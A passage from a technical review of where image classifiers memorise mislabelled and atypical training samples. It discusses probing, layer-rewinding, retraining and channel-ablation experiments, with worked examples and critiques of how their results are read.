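Measurements on real networks do not support the idea that the learned function forms narrow spikes around outliers. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022) trained convolutional networks of 64 different widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% noisy labels, for 4,000 epochs each. They then removed fine detail from each training image in small steps, and recorded the predictions and the steepness of the loss along the way.

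The loss was steepest around training images in networks just large enough to fit the whole training set, particularly around mislabelled images. The loss was much flatter in larger networks, which confidently predicted the wrong label for both a mislabelled image and altered versions of it. Gamba and colleagues found the same trend in ResNets trained with standard methods, although the ResNets became less accurate on the most strongly altered images.

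The linear model behaves similarly. It keeps predicting the wrong label for a flipped sample until the sample's private feature shrinks below 0.44 of its original size, so removing a little detail doesn't change the prediction.

Smoothness can therefore spread the error from a wrong label to the network's predictions for nearby pictures, though it helps when the nearby labels are right. In another experiment, Gamba and colleagues changed 80% of the labels in 20 of CIFAR-100's classes. Among networks large enough to fit all the labels, the larger ones had lower test error on the untouched classes, but not on the corrupted ones.

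These measurements average over mild alterations and would miss a rare direction in which the prediction changes abruptly. Arpit and colleagues searched for such directions. They call an image critical if some change of at most r in each pixel value alters the predicted label:

arg maxᵢ fᵢ(x) ≠ arg maxⱼ fⱼ(x̂) for some x̂ with ‖x − x̂‖∞ ≤ r,

where fᵢ is the network's output for class i. The critical sample ratio is the share of images in a set that are critical. They used r = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 255, far too small a change for a person to notice. Their search follows the gradient and adds random noise to each step, so that it can escape from places where the gradient is zero. It can still miss changes that exist, so the measured ratio is a lower limit.

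On held-out CIFAR-10 images, the ratio was higher for networks trained on random labels or random pixels than for networks trained on real data. When 20% to 80% of the labels were randomised, the ratio increased with the share of random labels, and it rose sharply when the networks moved from learning the real pattern to fitting the noise. Fitting outliers evidently brings decision boundaries closer to ordinary new images. The ratio does not show whether those boundaries lie near the outliers.

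On the training images, the ratio first rose and then fell. Arpit and colleagues explain that cross-entropy keeps pushing training images away from the boundary after the network has fitted them. Gamba and colleagues likewise saw the loss around training images become steeper and then flatter in networks large enough to fit all the labels. A mislabelled image can thus end up well inside a region with the wrong label, while new images elsewhere have become easier to misclassify.

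### Networks that only memorise

When all the labels are random, the training data no longer determines how the network classifies new images. In Attri and Guth's experiment, 20 networks agreed on their training images, but the labels they gave to a new image were spread evenly over the ten classes. They disagreed just as clearly when the training images were random pixels.

The linear model explains part of this. Gradient descent changes its weights only along combinations of the training samples. If the weights start at random values, the part of them at right angles to all the training samples never changes, so two models with different starts can agree on every training sample and differ elsewhere. When the labels are mostly correct, the shared feature gives new samples a strong common score, but with random labels its weight is close to zero. The linear model does not explain why Attri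 and Guth's networks became more confident on new images as they trained.

Attri and Guth also measured how wide a network must be to fit training sets of different sizes. With the batch size and step size held constant, the required width grew roughly as n^0.4 for random labels, between n^0.5 and n^0.7 for random pixels, and between n^0.2 and n^0.4 for true labels. The number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, so fitting twice as many random labels takes about 1.7 times as many weights, which is close to the doubling expected if each label needed a fixed number of weights.

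The number of epochs needed to reach 95% training accuracy followed the formula

t(n) = a + b/n.

The constant a was 10.3 for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels, while b was between 72,000 and 78,000 in all three cases. The total number of times the network processes an image is a × n + b, where n is the size of the training set. Training on random labels therefore takes about 35 presentations per image, plus about 75,000 more regardless of the size of the training set.

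This suggests a simpler explanation for why each image needs fewer presentations in a larger set. The network may need a warm-up of fixed length before it can fit anything efficiently, and a larger set divides that warm-up among more images. If so, the result is weaker evidence than it first appears that fitting some randomly labelled images helps the network fit others. Attri and Guth do not settle the cause.

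Arpit and colleagues found the opposite trend in fully connected networks trained on MNIST with noise images. Larger training sets took more epochs to fit, especially when they contained more noise. The researchers kept the network's size fixed and attributed the slowdown to its limited capacity. Attri and Guth's formula comes from a network wide enough to fit the whole dataset easily, so it probably stops applying as a network approaches the limit of what it can memorise.

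## Which layers carry wrong labels, and where right ones remain readable

A ten-layer network could learn to classify a cat picture mislabelled as a dog by processing it like any other cat picture in the first nine layers and changing the answer in the tenth. It could also move the picture's activations slightly towards those of dogs in every layer. The outputs would be the same, so to tell the two apart, researchers have to examine the activations of each layer, or change the weights of some layers and see how the output changes.

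### The case for the last layers

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measured how deep in a network a sample's label becomes readable. At each layer, their nearest-neighbour probe finds the training samples whose activations are closest to the sample's and predicts their most common label. A sample's prediction depth is the earliest layer where the probe predicts its label. If a picture labelled "dog" has mostly cats as neighbours in layers 1 to 6 and mostly dogs from layer 7 on, its prediction depth is 7. According to Maini and colleagues, Baldock and colleagues found that mislabelled samples reach their given label only in the final few layers, and concluded that early layers generalise while later layers memorise.

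However, the probe would switch to the wrong label only in late layers under almost any mechanism. In the early layers a mislabelled cat has activations like those of other cats, because it looks like them. If 10% of labels are wrong and spread evenly over nine other classes, only about 1 in 90 cats is labelled "dog", so nearly all of its neighbours are labelled "cat". The probe's prediction changes only when the picture's activations are close to those of samples labelled "dog". Earlier layers may already encode whatever distinguishes this cat from the others, and the probe would not detect it.

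Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021). They used techniques from statistical physics to estimate the radius and number of dimensions of the cloud of activations that each class's samples form in a layer. Small clouds with few dimensions are easier to separate. They found that memorisation happens mostly in the deeper layers, where the clouds shrink, and hardly affects the early layers. They therefore predicted that resetting the last few layers to their weights from before memorisation would restore accuracy on new data, and their experiments confirmed it. This is stronger evidence than a probe provides because the experiment changes the network, although better accuracy on new pictures does not by itself show what happened to the mislabelled ones.

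### Random labels with data augmentation

Many experiments on wrong labels train the network on exactly the same pictures in every epoch. Ordinary image training usually includes data augmentation, which alters each picture at random each time it is used. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) combined augmentation with completely random labels. They cropped, flipped and recoloured the pictures, sometimes turned them grey, and blended pairs of pictures along with their labels.

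Their networks had a convolutional encoder followed by a projector, a small fully connected part with one hidden layer. The networks still fitted every random label on the unaltered training pictures, but took far longer. The training loss hardly moved for as many as 3,000 epochs, then fell rapidly.

Anagnostidis and colleagues tested what the encoder had learned by applying a nearest-neighbour probe with 20 neighbours to its output. They gave the probe the true labels of the training pictures and tested it on new pictures. The table shows the probe's accuracy for a ResNet-18.

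| Dataset | Untrained network | Random labels, no augmentation | Random labels, augmentation | True labels, augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40.6% | 12.4% | 76.2% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 16.6% | 5.0% | 42.7% | 68.2% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 4.6% | 2.4% | 33.4% | 46.6% |

Without augmentation, training on random labels made the encoder's features much worse than those of an untrained network. The damage grew with depth, and at the shallowest layer probed, accuracy fell only from 36.9% to 34.3%. With augmentation, training on the same random labels produced features that separated the true classes fairly well.

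Anagnostidis and colleagues also trained the probe to predict the random labels instead of the true ones. With augmentation, it did no better than guessing throughout the encoder, then improved sharply in the projector. Accuracy on the true labels stayed above that of an untrained network throughout the encoder, then collapsed in the projector. They conclude that only the very last layers memorise.

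Their explanation starts from the number of different pictures. If every altered copy had its own random label, the network would eventually have too many to fit. When they tried this with increasing numbers of copies, fitting became harder and finally failed within the 980,000 training steps they allowed. Copies of one picture actually share a label, so the network can fit them all by responding to what the copies have in common. To measure this, they compared the distances between copies with the distances between different pictures:

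I(x) = E‖q(T₁(x)) − q(T₂(x))‖ / E‖q(x) − q(x′)‖.

Here q(x) is a layer's output for picture x, T₁ and T₂ are random alterations, and x′ is a different picture. A value of 0 means the alterations make no difference to the output. The average was 0.867 for an untrained network and 0.989 after training on random labels without augmentation. Training on random labels with augmentation gave 0.680, close to the 0.691 for true labels with augmentation. Features that stay the same when a picture of a cat is cropped or recoloured tend to respond to the cat's shape, and other cats have similar shapes.

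A further experiment shows that the copies have to be of the same picture. Anagnostidis and colleagues took 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels and replaced each one's altered copies with 50 different pictures of the same true class, all given the original's random label. The probe's accuracy was 12.4%, compared with 54.7% for ordinary augmentation of the same 1,000 pictures.

This is the closest any image network in these studies comes to a look-up in its last layers, with the encoder recognising the picture and the projector assigning its label. The encoder must still keep pictures of the same class distinct, or the projector could not give them different labels, but a probe that takes a vote among 20 neighbours would miss those differences. All the labels were random, and the layers might divide the work differently when only a minority are wrong.

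### Resetting one layer at a time

Maini and colleagues (2023) tested whether individual layers are necessary for fitting wrong labels. They trained two sizes of ResNet and a vision transformer with 10% of the labels wrong, and saved each network's weights after every epoch. After training, they reset one layer to its weights from an earlier epoch, which they call layer rewinding. They left the other layers unchanged and measured accuracy on the training set.

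Rewinding the final layers had little effect on the mislabelled samples. Many layers could be rewound to a point before the network had fitted most of the wrong labels without losing accuracy on those labels. The layers that mattered were at different depths in different networks, and they also mattered for correctly labelled samples.

Maini and colleagues point out that layers may change at different speeds during training, so rewinding will make a layer that reached its final weights early seem unimportant. A large drop is also hard to interpret, because the later layers may simply no longer fit the activations they receive.

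They therefore added a second experiment, layer retraining. They reset one layer to its random starting weights, froze all the other layers, and trained the reset layer for up to 20 epochs on only the correctly labelled samples. For most layers, including the last few, the ResNet-9 then predicted the wrong label for nearly 100% of the mislabelled samples, even though the layer had not trained on those labels since its reset.

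This happens because the frozen layers had trained on the mislabelled samples. Suppose the last internal layer has two neurons, a and b, with activations (1, 0) for ordinary cats and (0, 1) for dogs. The earlier layers have learned to give one cat mislabelled as a dog the activations (1, 1.5). If a new output layer trained on clean samples computes the cat logit minus the dog logit as a − b, the result is +1 for ordinary cats, −1 for dogs and −0.5 for the mislabelled cat. The network again classifies that cat as a dog, because the frozen layers had already made its activations more like a dog's than an ordinary cat's.

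The same can happen when researchers reset an earlier layer. The frozen layers above it work only with activations similar to those they received during the original training, so training the reset layer on clean samples pushes it towards doing roughly what it did before. The details that set the mislabelled cat apart may then still pass through it.

A high score after retraining shows that the other layers contain enough information to produce the wrong labels. Otherwise the network would mostly give the true labels, and its accuracy on the wrong ones would be close to zero. A low score does not show that the reset layer had stored the wrong labels. In the example, an output layer that computes 2a − b also classifies the clean samples correctly, with +2 for cats and −1 for dogs, but it gives the mislabelled cat +0.5, which is the true label. The frozen layers and their activations are the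 same, so the difference comes only from the solution that training happened to reach.

Maini and colleagues saw this on MNIST. While they were retraining the fifth layer, accuracy on the wrong labels rose above 70% but had fallen below 10% by the end. The frozen layers did not change during retraining, so the low final accuracy cannot mean that they lacked the information.

They repeated the experiments with atypical samples in place of mislabelled ones, choosing samples with a C-score below 0.5. The effects of rewinding were again spread over several layers. After they retrained any single layer on the remaining samples, the network classified all the atypical ones correctly. Feldman and Zhang's experiment with a retrained last layer is consistent with this.

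These results rule out a simple version of the late-layer account, in which one particular layer near the output holds the exceptions. They do not show that the network can do without all the last layers at once, since it may be able to do without either of two layers but not both.

### Where a label can be read and where it is stored

Stephenson and colleagues reset several final layers together and looked at new data, whereas Maini and colleagues reset one layer at a time and looked at mislabelled training samples. A single mechanism could produce both results and late prediction depths.

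In a hypothetical network with eight layers, cats sit at 0 on a line and dogs at 11, and the network classifies any picture past 5.5 as a dog. To fit one mislabelled cat, training has changed every layer to move the picture one unit towards the dogs. The picture is at 5 after the fifth layer and 6 after the sixth, so its prediction depth is 6.

| Layers reset to before memorisation | Final position of the mislabelled cat | Prediction |
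|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | Dog |
| Any single layer | 7 | Dog |
| The last three | 5 | Cat |
| The first three | 5 | Cat |

A probe can read the wrong label only from the last three layers, and resetting those layers removes it. However, they store no more of the wrong label than the first three layers do. A probe shows where the effects of earlier changes have added up to a different answer. Researchers have to change the weights to find out which ones produce that answer.

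The example deliberately has all layers contribute equally. In a real network, some layers probably contribute more than others, and Stephenson and colleagues' finding that early layers hardly change suggests that later layers contribute more. The last row of the table is the missing comparison. Resetting the first few layers of a real network might also remove the wrong labels, but it could harm predictions on correctly labelled samples so much that the result would mean little.

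For the same reason, a nearest-neighbour probe can hardly distinguish an override near the output from small shifts spread over all the layers. But late prediction depth is evidence against a look-up that takes effect in an early layer and immediately places the picture among dogs.

### How classes differ

Most of this evidence comes from labels that researchers corrupted. In *Neural Representations Reveal Distinct Modes of Class Fitting in Residual Convolutional Networks*, Jamroż and Kurdziel instead studied samples that networks memorise in ordinary data. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet and recorded the activations at four depths. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture to the activations for each class at each depth.

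They then compared samples with memorisation scores above 0.9 with the least memorised samples and with a random selection. At each depth, they measured how much the distributions of each pair of classes differed. In all three groups, the classes became distinct mainly between the second and third measuring points. The memorised samples followed nearly the same course, though their classes were slightly less distinct. There was no sign that the network handled these samples in a separate, later stage.

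The comparison used only four measuring points, so it could miss a delay of a few layers. It also describes groups of samples, so it does not give the depth at which any one sample takes on its label. Most of the memorised CIFAR-100 samples were probably atypical rather than mislabelled, and in those cases the network had no true label to override.

Jamroż and Kurdziel also found that, at the two deeper measuring points, the classes fell into two sharply separated groups in how the network represented them. In one group, the fitted distributions had a much higher density around the samples. These samples were no closer to one another on average, but their distribution was far less like a single bell-shaped cluster. Jamroż and Kurdziel infer that each of these classes consists of several compact, separate clusters.

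The difference is related to memorisation. In the low-density classes, samples in denser regions had lower memorisation scores on average, as expected if they resemble many others. The average score jumped at the switch to the high-density classes, then stayed roughly level as density increased. High-density classes were also easier to disturb with small changes to the input. This fits Feldman's account of classes as collections of many small subpopulations, whose members a network may have to memorise.

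The two groups did not appear in a convolutional network without residual connections, the shortcuts that add a block's input to its output in a ResNet. Plain convolutional networks fit outliers too, so memorisation does not require this division. But the result suggests that an atypical sample's activations depend on how the network represents the rest of its class.

### Reading the true label

If wrong labels dominate only near the output, the true ones should be readable in earlier layers. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for them with a new angle-based probe, which uses the same corrupted labels as the network did. For each class, the probe takes the activations of all training samples with that label and finds the main directions in which they vary, enough to account for 99% of the variance. These directions define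 a subspace, such as a plane through the origin. To classify a new picture, the probe measures the angle between the picture's activations and each subspace, then chooses the class with the smallest angle.

Ketha and Ramaswamy use the term latent generalisation for accuracy on new data that the probe can recover from the network's activations but that the network's own outputs do not show. The table gives the network's test accuracy, then the probe's test accuracy in its best layer. The noise rates are the actual shares of wrong labels, which are lower than the shares of labels they redrew.

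| Network and dataset | 18% wrong | 36% wrong | 54% wrong | 72% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 87% → 97% | 73% → 96% | 54% → 95% | 32% → 83% |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 78% → 84% | 61% → 82% | 43% → 80% | 26% → 74% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 67% → 67% | 52% → 62% | 34% → 58% | 20% → 44% |

Five other common probes reached similar accuracies, and none was consistently best. When Ketha and Ramaswamy built the angle probe from the true labels instead, its accuracy at the highest noise rate rose to about 96% on MNIST and 66% on CIFAR-10. This probe uses information the network was never given, so it measures the quality of the features rather than what anyone could recover from the corrupted data.

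These figures are for new pictures. Ketha and Ramaswamy also used the probe to correct the labels of the training pictures. The next table shows how many of the wrong labels the probe replaced with the true ones, in the layer where it classified new pictures best.

| Network and dataset | 18% wrong | 36% wrong | 54% wrong | 72% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, MNIST | 93.7% | 91.3% | 87.6% | 72.1% |
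| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 81.4% | 79.2% | 76.2% | 66.2% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 77.6% | 38.7% | 19.9% | 7.8% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 17.7% | 11.5% | 12.3% | 5.5% |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 5.6% | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.2% |

At the lowest noise rate, the convolutional network for MNIST fitted 99.3% of its given labels, but at least one internal layer still placed the great majority of mislabelled digits with their true class. This is strong evidence against an early look-up in that network, especially since the probe was built from the wrong labels of these same digits.

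The low figures for CIFAR-10 are much harder to interpret, because the angle probe can memorise labels by itself. Ketha and Ramaswamy showed this by taking networks trained only on true labels, corrupting the labels afterwards, and building the probe from the corrupted labels. For the fully connected CIFAR-10 network with 72% of the labels wrong, the probe reproduced nearly all the corrupted labels, although the network had never trained on any of them. A probe this flexible would return a training picture's wrong label regardless of what the network had learned. A fairer test would build the probe without the mislabelled pictures.

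The layer where the probe best classifies new pictures need not be the one where it best recovers the true labels of mislabelled training pictures. In the fully connected MNIST network with 36% wrong labels, the probe gave more than 90% of all training pictures their true label in the second of four hidden layers. Even if it classified all the correctly labelled pictures correctly, it must have recovered the true labels of at least 72% of the mislabelled ones, compared with 39% in the layer that was best for new digits. The true label was evidently easier to read in the middle of this network than in at least one other layer, which we would expect from either an override or gradual shifts.

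### What untrained networks can do

Even random weights preserve much of the similarity between pictures, and a probe can use it, so the network need not have learned the labels that a probe can read. Ketha and Ramaswamy found that the angle probe on an untrained network was more accurate than the trained network's own outputs, except at low noise rates.

In most cases the probe did even better on the trained network than on the untrained one, so training on partly wrong labels had improved the features. There were exceptions at high noise rates, including the MNIST network with 72% wrong labels. Its rise from 32% to 83% is the largest in the first table, but the probe did even better on the same network before training. The rise therefore shows only that MNIST digits are easy to tell apart and that training on wrong labels had not destroyed the differences between them.

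In their later study, Ketha and Ramaswamy tracked the probe's accuracy on new pictures during training. In most networks, it rose together with the network's own accuracy until the early peak. In the best layers, it then fell less than the network's and levelled off. The probe may therefore be recovering mostly what the network learned before it began to memorise. The early layers of ResNet-18 did not follow this pattern. At high noise rates, the probe was more accurate on those layers before any training than the whole network was at its peak.

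### A linear probe and an edit to the last layer

A successful probe may itself do work that the rest of the network could not easily do. Ketha and Ramaswamy proved that the angle probe chooses the class c with the largest value of

(x · p₁ᶜ)² + (x · p₂ᶜ)² + … + (x · pₖᶜ)²,

where x is the vector of activations and p₁ᶜ to pₖᶜ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace of class c. The squares make the probe quadratic, whereas the last layer of a network can only form weighted sums.

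They therefore designed a linear alternative that keeps a single direction vᶜ for each class, the one along which the class's activations extend furthest from the origin. This direction points towards the side where most of the class lies, and the probe chooses the class with the largest x · vᶜ. The linear probe often did better than the angle probe, especially at high noise rates, but the angle probe was clearly better in the early layers of ResNet-18, which have 16,384 activations each.

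Ketha and Ramaswamy also tried standard linear probes, which are trained to reproduce the given labels. In many networks, at least one layer's probe lost accuracy on new pictures along with the network itself. They suggest that a probe trained to match corrupted labels loses accuracy on true ones, just as the network does. A single direction per class behaves more like an average, in which scattered wrong labels largely cancel out. Whether the true labels seem readable therefore depends partly on how the probe uses the wrong ones.

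Because the new probe is linear, it can replace the network's output layer. Ketha and Ramaswamy replaced the output weights with the class directions from the last internal layer and set the biases, the constants added to each logit, to zero. The network then gives the same answers as the probe. In most of their networks, making this change in the later part of training raised accuracy on new pictures and required no further training or clean labels.

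The edit also changed the predictions for the training pictures. In several of the networks, accuracy on the given labels settled at about the share of those labels that were correct. With 36% wrong labels, that would be about 64%, as expected from a network that gives nearly every picture its true label. In these networks, the output weights were evidently necessary for reproducing the wrong labels.

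This seems to contradict the retraining experiment, in which a new output layer restored the wrong labels. The two-neuron example shows how both results are possible. The activations (1, 1.5) give "dog" with one set of output weights and "cat" with another, and both sets classify ordinary cats and dogs correctly. The edit may therefore work by removing the effect of differences that the earlier layers still pass on. It shows that changing a few weights can undo the wrong labels, but not that those weights alone had stored them.

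Whether the edit works also depends on the type of network. It failed on ResNet-18, lowering accuracy at the lower noise rates. The probes had found no better features in that network's later layers than its own outputs showed. This is consistent with Maini and colleagues' results for ResNet-9, in which the layers before the output already held enough information to restore the wrong labels. The networks where the edit worked have one or more fully connected layers before the output, and this may cause more of the fitting to happen at the end of the network.

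Ketha and Ramaswamy also made the edit after 40 epochs and then trained the network for another 60 on the same corrupted labels. Accuracy on new pictures usually fell again, though in most cases less than without the edit. In one network it ended up lower than without it. They ran each case only once.

### How much label noise changes the features

Probes test whether a layer contains the information needed for a particular set of labels. Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, compared layers without using any labels. For each picture, they found its nearest neighbour in layer A, then looked up how near the same neighbour was in layer B. With N pictures, their measure is

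Δ(A → B) = (2/N) × (average rank in B of the nearest neighbour in A).

With 2,000 pictures and an average rank of 50, Δ is 0.05. If the two layers are unrelated, the average rank is about 1,000 and Δ is about 1. The layers can belong to different networks. Δ(A → B) can differ from Δ(B → A) if one layer holds more information than the other.

Umar and colleagues trained fully connected networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST digits and convolutional networks on all of CIFAR-10, varying the width of both. They compared the last hidden layer of networks trained on clean labels with that of networks trained with some wrong labels. As the networks became wider, Δ fell towards zero in both directions, so in very wide networks moderate label noise barely changed which pictures the hidden layer placed close together.

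The logits, by contrast, gave the same picture different neighbours in two networks trained on the same noisy labels from different starting weights, even when the networks were very wide. This difference grew with the noise. The logits were also harder to predict from the hidden layer when there was more noise. In the convolutional networks, which had four hidden layers, this drop in predictability appeared only between the last hidden layer and the logits. Umar and colleagues conclude that label noise mainly degrades the last layer.

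They took all these measurements on test pictures, so the results provide limited evidence about outliers. A hidden layer could process new pictures almost as if all training labels had been correct, yet respond unusually to the few thousand training pictures with wrong labels. The private features in the linear model from the previous section behave this way because they are zero for every new sample. Very wide layers may also agree because training hardly changes them. For MNIST, Umar and colleagues found that as networks got wider, the features of those trained on true labels and those with random weights also predicted each other better.

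When all the labels were random, training did make the features worse. In wide networks, the hidden layer held less information than one with random weights, and a classifier that used it to recognise MNIST digits was less accurate. Anagnostidis and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-10 without augmentation. Ketha and Ramaswamy report the opposite, using an angle probe built from true labels. In every network they tested, the probe did better on at least one layer when the network had been trained entirely on random labels than when it was untrained. It reached 95% accuracy on new digits in the last hidden layer of their MNIST network. They searched for the best of several layers and used a different kind of probe, and either could explain the disagreement.

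## Which neurons and channels carry the wrong labels

The layers that matter most for mislabelled samples also matter for correctly labelled ones, but the two kinds of sample could still depend on different neurons or channels within those layers. To find out, researchers switch them off individually or record which samples activate them.

### Early evidence from single units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, switched off units in random order and tracked accuracy on the training set. Networks trained on partly or wholly random labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on true labels, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They concluded that networks that memorise rely more on single directions, by which they mean the activation of one unit or a weighted sum of several. They reasoned that memorising takes up more of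 a network's capacity, so a randomly chosen unit is more likely to matter.

The result does not show how many units the network needs to fit each wrong label. If each label depended on five units and was lost when any one of them was switched off, switching off a random 10% of all units would lose 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41% of the labels. Accuracy could fall just as fast if each label depended slightly on hundreds of units and the network predicted it by only a small margin.

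Reliance on single units is also a poor measure of how much a network memorises. Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations to a standard range, made networks more robust to losing units. But *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) reports that networks with it fitted wrong labels better in 18 of 20 cases. Networks trained with dropout on random labels tolerated losing about as many units as dropout had switched off during training, but failed quickly when more were removed. Morcos and colleagues suggest that such networks store just enough copies of their information to withstand the dropout used in training.

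In their 2020 study, Theunissen and colleagues recorded which training samples activate each neuron. They trained fully connected networks with ten hidden layers on MNIST and two similar datasets, corrupting either the labels or the images. For each neuron and class, they calculated

polarisation = 2 |1/2 − r|,

where r is the corrupted share of the samples in that class that activate the neuron. A neuron that responds only to clean samples or only to corrupted ones scores 1, and an even mixture scores 0. Most neurons scored high, though less so in the early layers when the labels were corrupted. Theunissen and colleagues concluded that networks dedicate some of their units to corrupted samples and others to clean ones.

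This measure can exaggerate the separation. At a noise rate of 10%, a neuron that responds equally to clean and corrupted samples has r = 0.1 and scores 0.8, so high scores are the best evidence of separation when the noise rate is near 50%. The separation was especially strong for noise images, which are easy to tell apart from digits.

Theunissen and colleagues also suggest why wrong labels affect accuracy on new data much more than noise images do. Neurons fitted to noise images stay inactive for normal pictures, but those fitted to mislabelled digits also respond to new digits, because a mislabelled digit looks like any other. Even if wrong labels had their own neurons, those neurons could still interfere with normal predictions.

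### Searching for the channels behind one prediction

Maini and colleagues (2023) looked for the units that matter for each sample individually. They trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels wrong, and tested 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 clean training samples. They used a greedy search, choosing the best next channel at each step without checking whether another combination would work better overall.

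At each step, Maini and colleagues compute the gradient of

ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ) − (average loss on a random batch of training samples),

where ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ) is the loss on the chosen sample with its given label. They select the channel with the largest entry in this gradient, which should be the one that most affects this sample while sparing the others. They set the channel's activation to zero, recompute the gradient in the damaged network and choose the next channel. The search stops when the network no longer predicts the given label.

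They also add random noise to the picture and average the network's output over five noisy versions. Without this step, the search might exploit the same weakness as an adversarial attack. Such a weakness depends on exact pixel values, so it is less likely to survive random noise.

The search removed an average of 5.1 channels to change the prediction for a mislabelled sample and 15.7 for a clean one. More than 90% of the mislabelled samples needed fewer than ten. Maini and colleagues suggest using this count to detect wrong labels. The critical channels for both kinds of sample were spread similarly over the layers, so no layer was specialised for wrong labels. Accuracy on the rest of the training set was about 10 percentage points higher after the removals for a mislabelled sample than after those for a clean one.

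Maini and colleagues conclude that a few neurons, scattered over many layers, are responsible for memorising a sample. The difference in lost accuracy between clean and mislabelled samples adds little support, because the search removed about three times as many channels for clean samples. If every removed channel lowered accuracy by 1 percentage point, the difference would be 10.6 points even if the channels for mislabelled samples were no different from any others. A better comparison would measure the loss after removing the same number of channels for both groups.

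### A small store or a small margin

The lower count has a similar problem. The search removes channels only until the margin is gone, so the count measures how much evidence the network can lose before its answer changes, which can be much less than the evidence that supports the answer. In the invented example below, every channel adds 0.5 to one of two logits.

| | Channels for the given label | Channels for the other label | Margin | Removals needed |
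|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat labelled "dog" | 25 | 20 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Cat labelled "cat" | 30 | 14 | 8 | 17 |

In the example, twenty-five channels support the wrong label, but removing any six changes the prediction. These counts are close to those Maini and colleagues found, even though no small set of channels in the example stores the wrong labels.

A general inequality leads to the same conclusion. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves that a change can alter a prediction only if

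γ ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖,

where γ is the margin and Δ is the vector of changes in the logits. The paper applies this to altered images, but the proof uses only the logits before and after the change, so it also covers ablation. If each removal changes the logits by a vector of length at most δ, changing the prediction takes at least γ/(√2 δ) removals. With δ = 1, that is at least 4 for a margin of 5 and at least 12 for a margin of 16. The minimum rises with the margin regardless of how the network stores its labels.

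Mislabelled samples probably have smaller margins. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (2020) builds a detection method on the expectation that they have smaller logit margins throughout training. In *The Missing Margin*, Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (2023) measured a related quantity in fully trained networks, the shortest distance an image has to move in pixel space before its prediction changes. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, this distance was significantly smaller for mislabelled samples and noise images than for clean samples in the same network.

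This distance differs from the logit margin. A picture can be close to a decision boundary because its margin is small or because the logits change steeply nearby, and only a small margin would directly explain the low ablation counts. The measurements therefore support the small-margin explanation but do not prove it.

Memorised samples can have large margins. In language models, *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) found margins of 8.79 and 7.68 on memorised text, roughly four times those on other text. Removing some attention heads, the parts of the model that pass information between words, cut these margins to 3.60 and 3.86 and left the others nearly unchanged. Small initial margins cannot explain this drop. The result may not carry over to wrong labels, though, because memorised text usually continues in a plausible way, whereas a network that fits a wrong label has to override the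 evidence for the right one.

Researchers could separate the two explanations for image classifiers by pairing each mislabelled sample with a clean one that has the same logit margin, measured with the same input noise, and running the search on both. If the mislabelled samples still needed fewer removals, their labels would depend on fewer channels. If the difference disappeared, the margin would be enough to explain it. Maini and colleagues did not match their samples in this way, and no published experiment seems to have done so.

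*Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (2024) measures activations instead of changed predictions. Its score, UnitMem, measures how much a unit responds to a single training image. As a check, training two units further on one image raised only those two units' scores. However, the networks in that study learned without labels, and a unit can respond strongly to one image without affecting the predicted class.

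Researchers should also check that a search can find a store of wrong labels when one exists. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) tested methods for finding the layers where language models memorise wrong labels by letting training on the noisy task change only two known layers at a time. For one family of models, a gradient-based method found the right layers barely more often than chance. A similar test of the greedy search would need a network whose wrong labels are known to depend on particular channels.

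Changing one prediction does not prove that the stored information is gone. *Finding NeMo* (2024) reports that five or fewer neurons were responsible for two-thirds of the images that an image generator reproduced exactly. *Finding DoRI* (2025) disputes that such memories are local. It found that other inputs produced the same images through different activations, and that different pruning methods selected different weights for the same image. For a mislabelled cat, a comparable check would be to crop or shift the picture after the ablation and see whether the network goes back to predicting "dog".

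### Rare groups with correct labels

Two later studies used similar ablations on rare samples with correct labels. In *FairDropout*, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025) trained a ResNet-50 to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up only 1% of the training set, so the network could do well by associating blond hair with women. The greedy search had to remove considerably fewer channels to change the predictions for blond men than for other people. In about 75% of cases, removing the channels found for one blond man improved accuracy on the worst-performing group of new photographs. Those channels evidently did not hold a feature the network needed to recognise blond men in general. As with the mislabelled pictures, though, a small margin could explain why so few channels had to be removed.

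*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on synthetic pictures of land birds and water birds, most of them shown on the matching background. Switching off the one to three channels with the largest gradients for each group changed training accuracy by up to 11.96 percentage points for birds on the wrong background and by at most 2.15 for the others.

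Before the ablation, the network classified about 97% of the training birds correctly when the background matched, but only 47.8% of land birds on water and 69.6% of water birds on land. Groups with so many errors are likely to contain many samples with small margins, so almost any damage to the network would change more of their predictions.

You and colleagues also report that accuracy on new birds from the rare groups stayed relatively stable while training accuracy fell. This is better evidence of memorisation, because new birds from the same groups probably have small margins too. It is not conclusive, because damage can correct some predictions while spoiling others, leaving accuracy about the same.

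### Example-tied dropout

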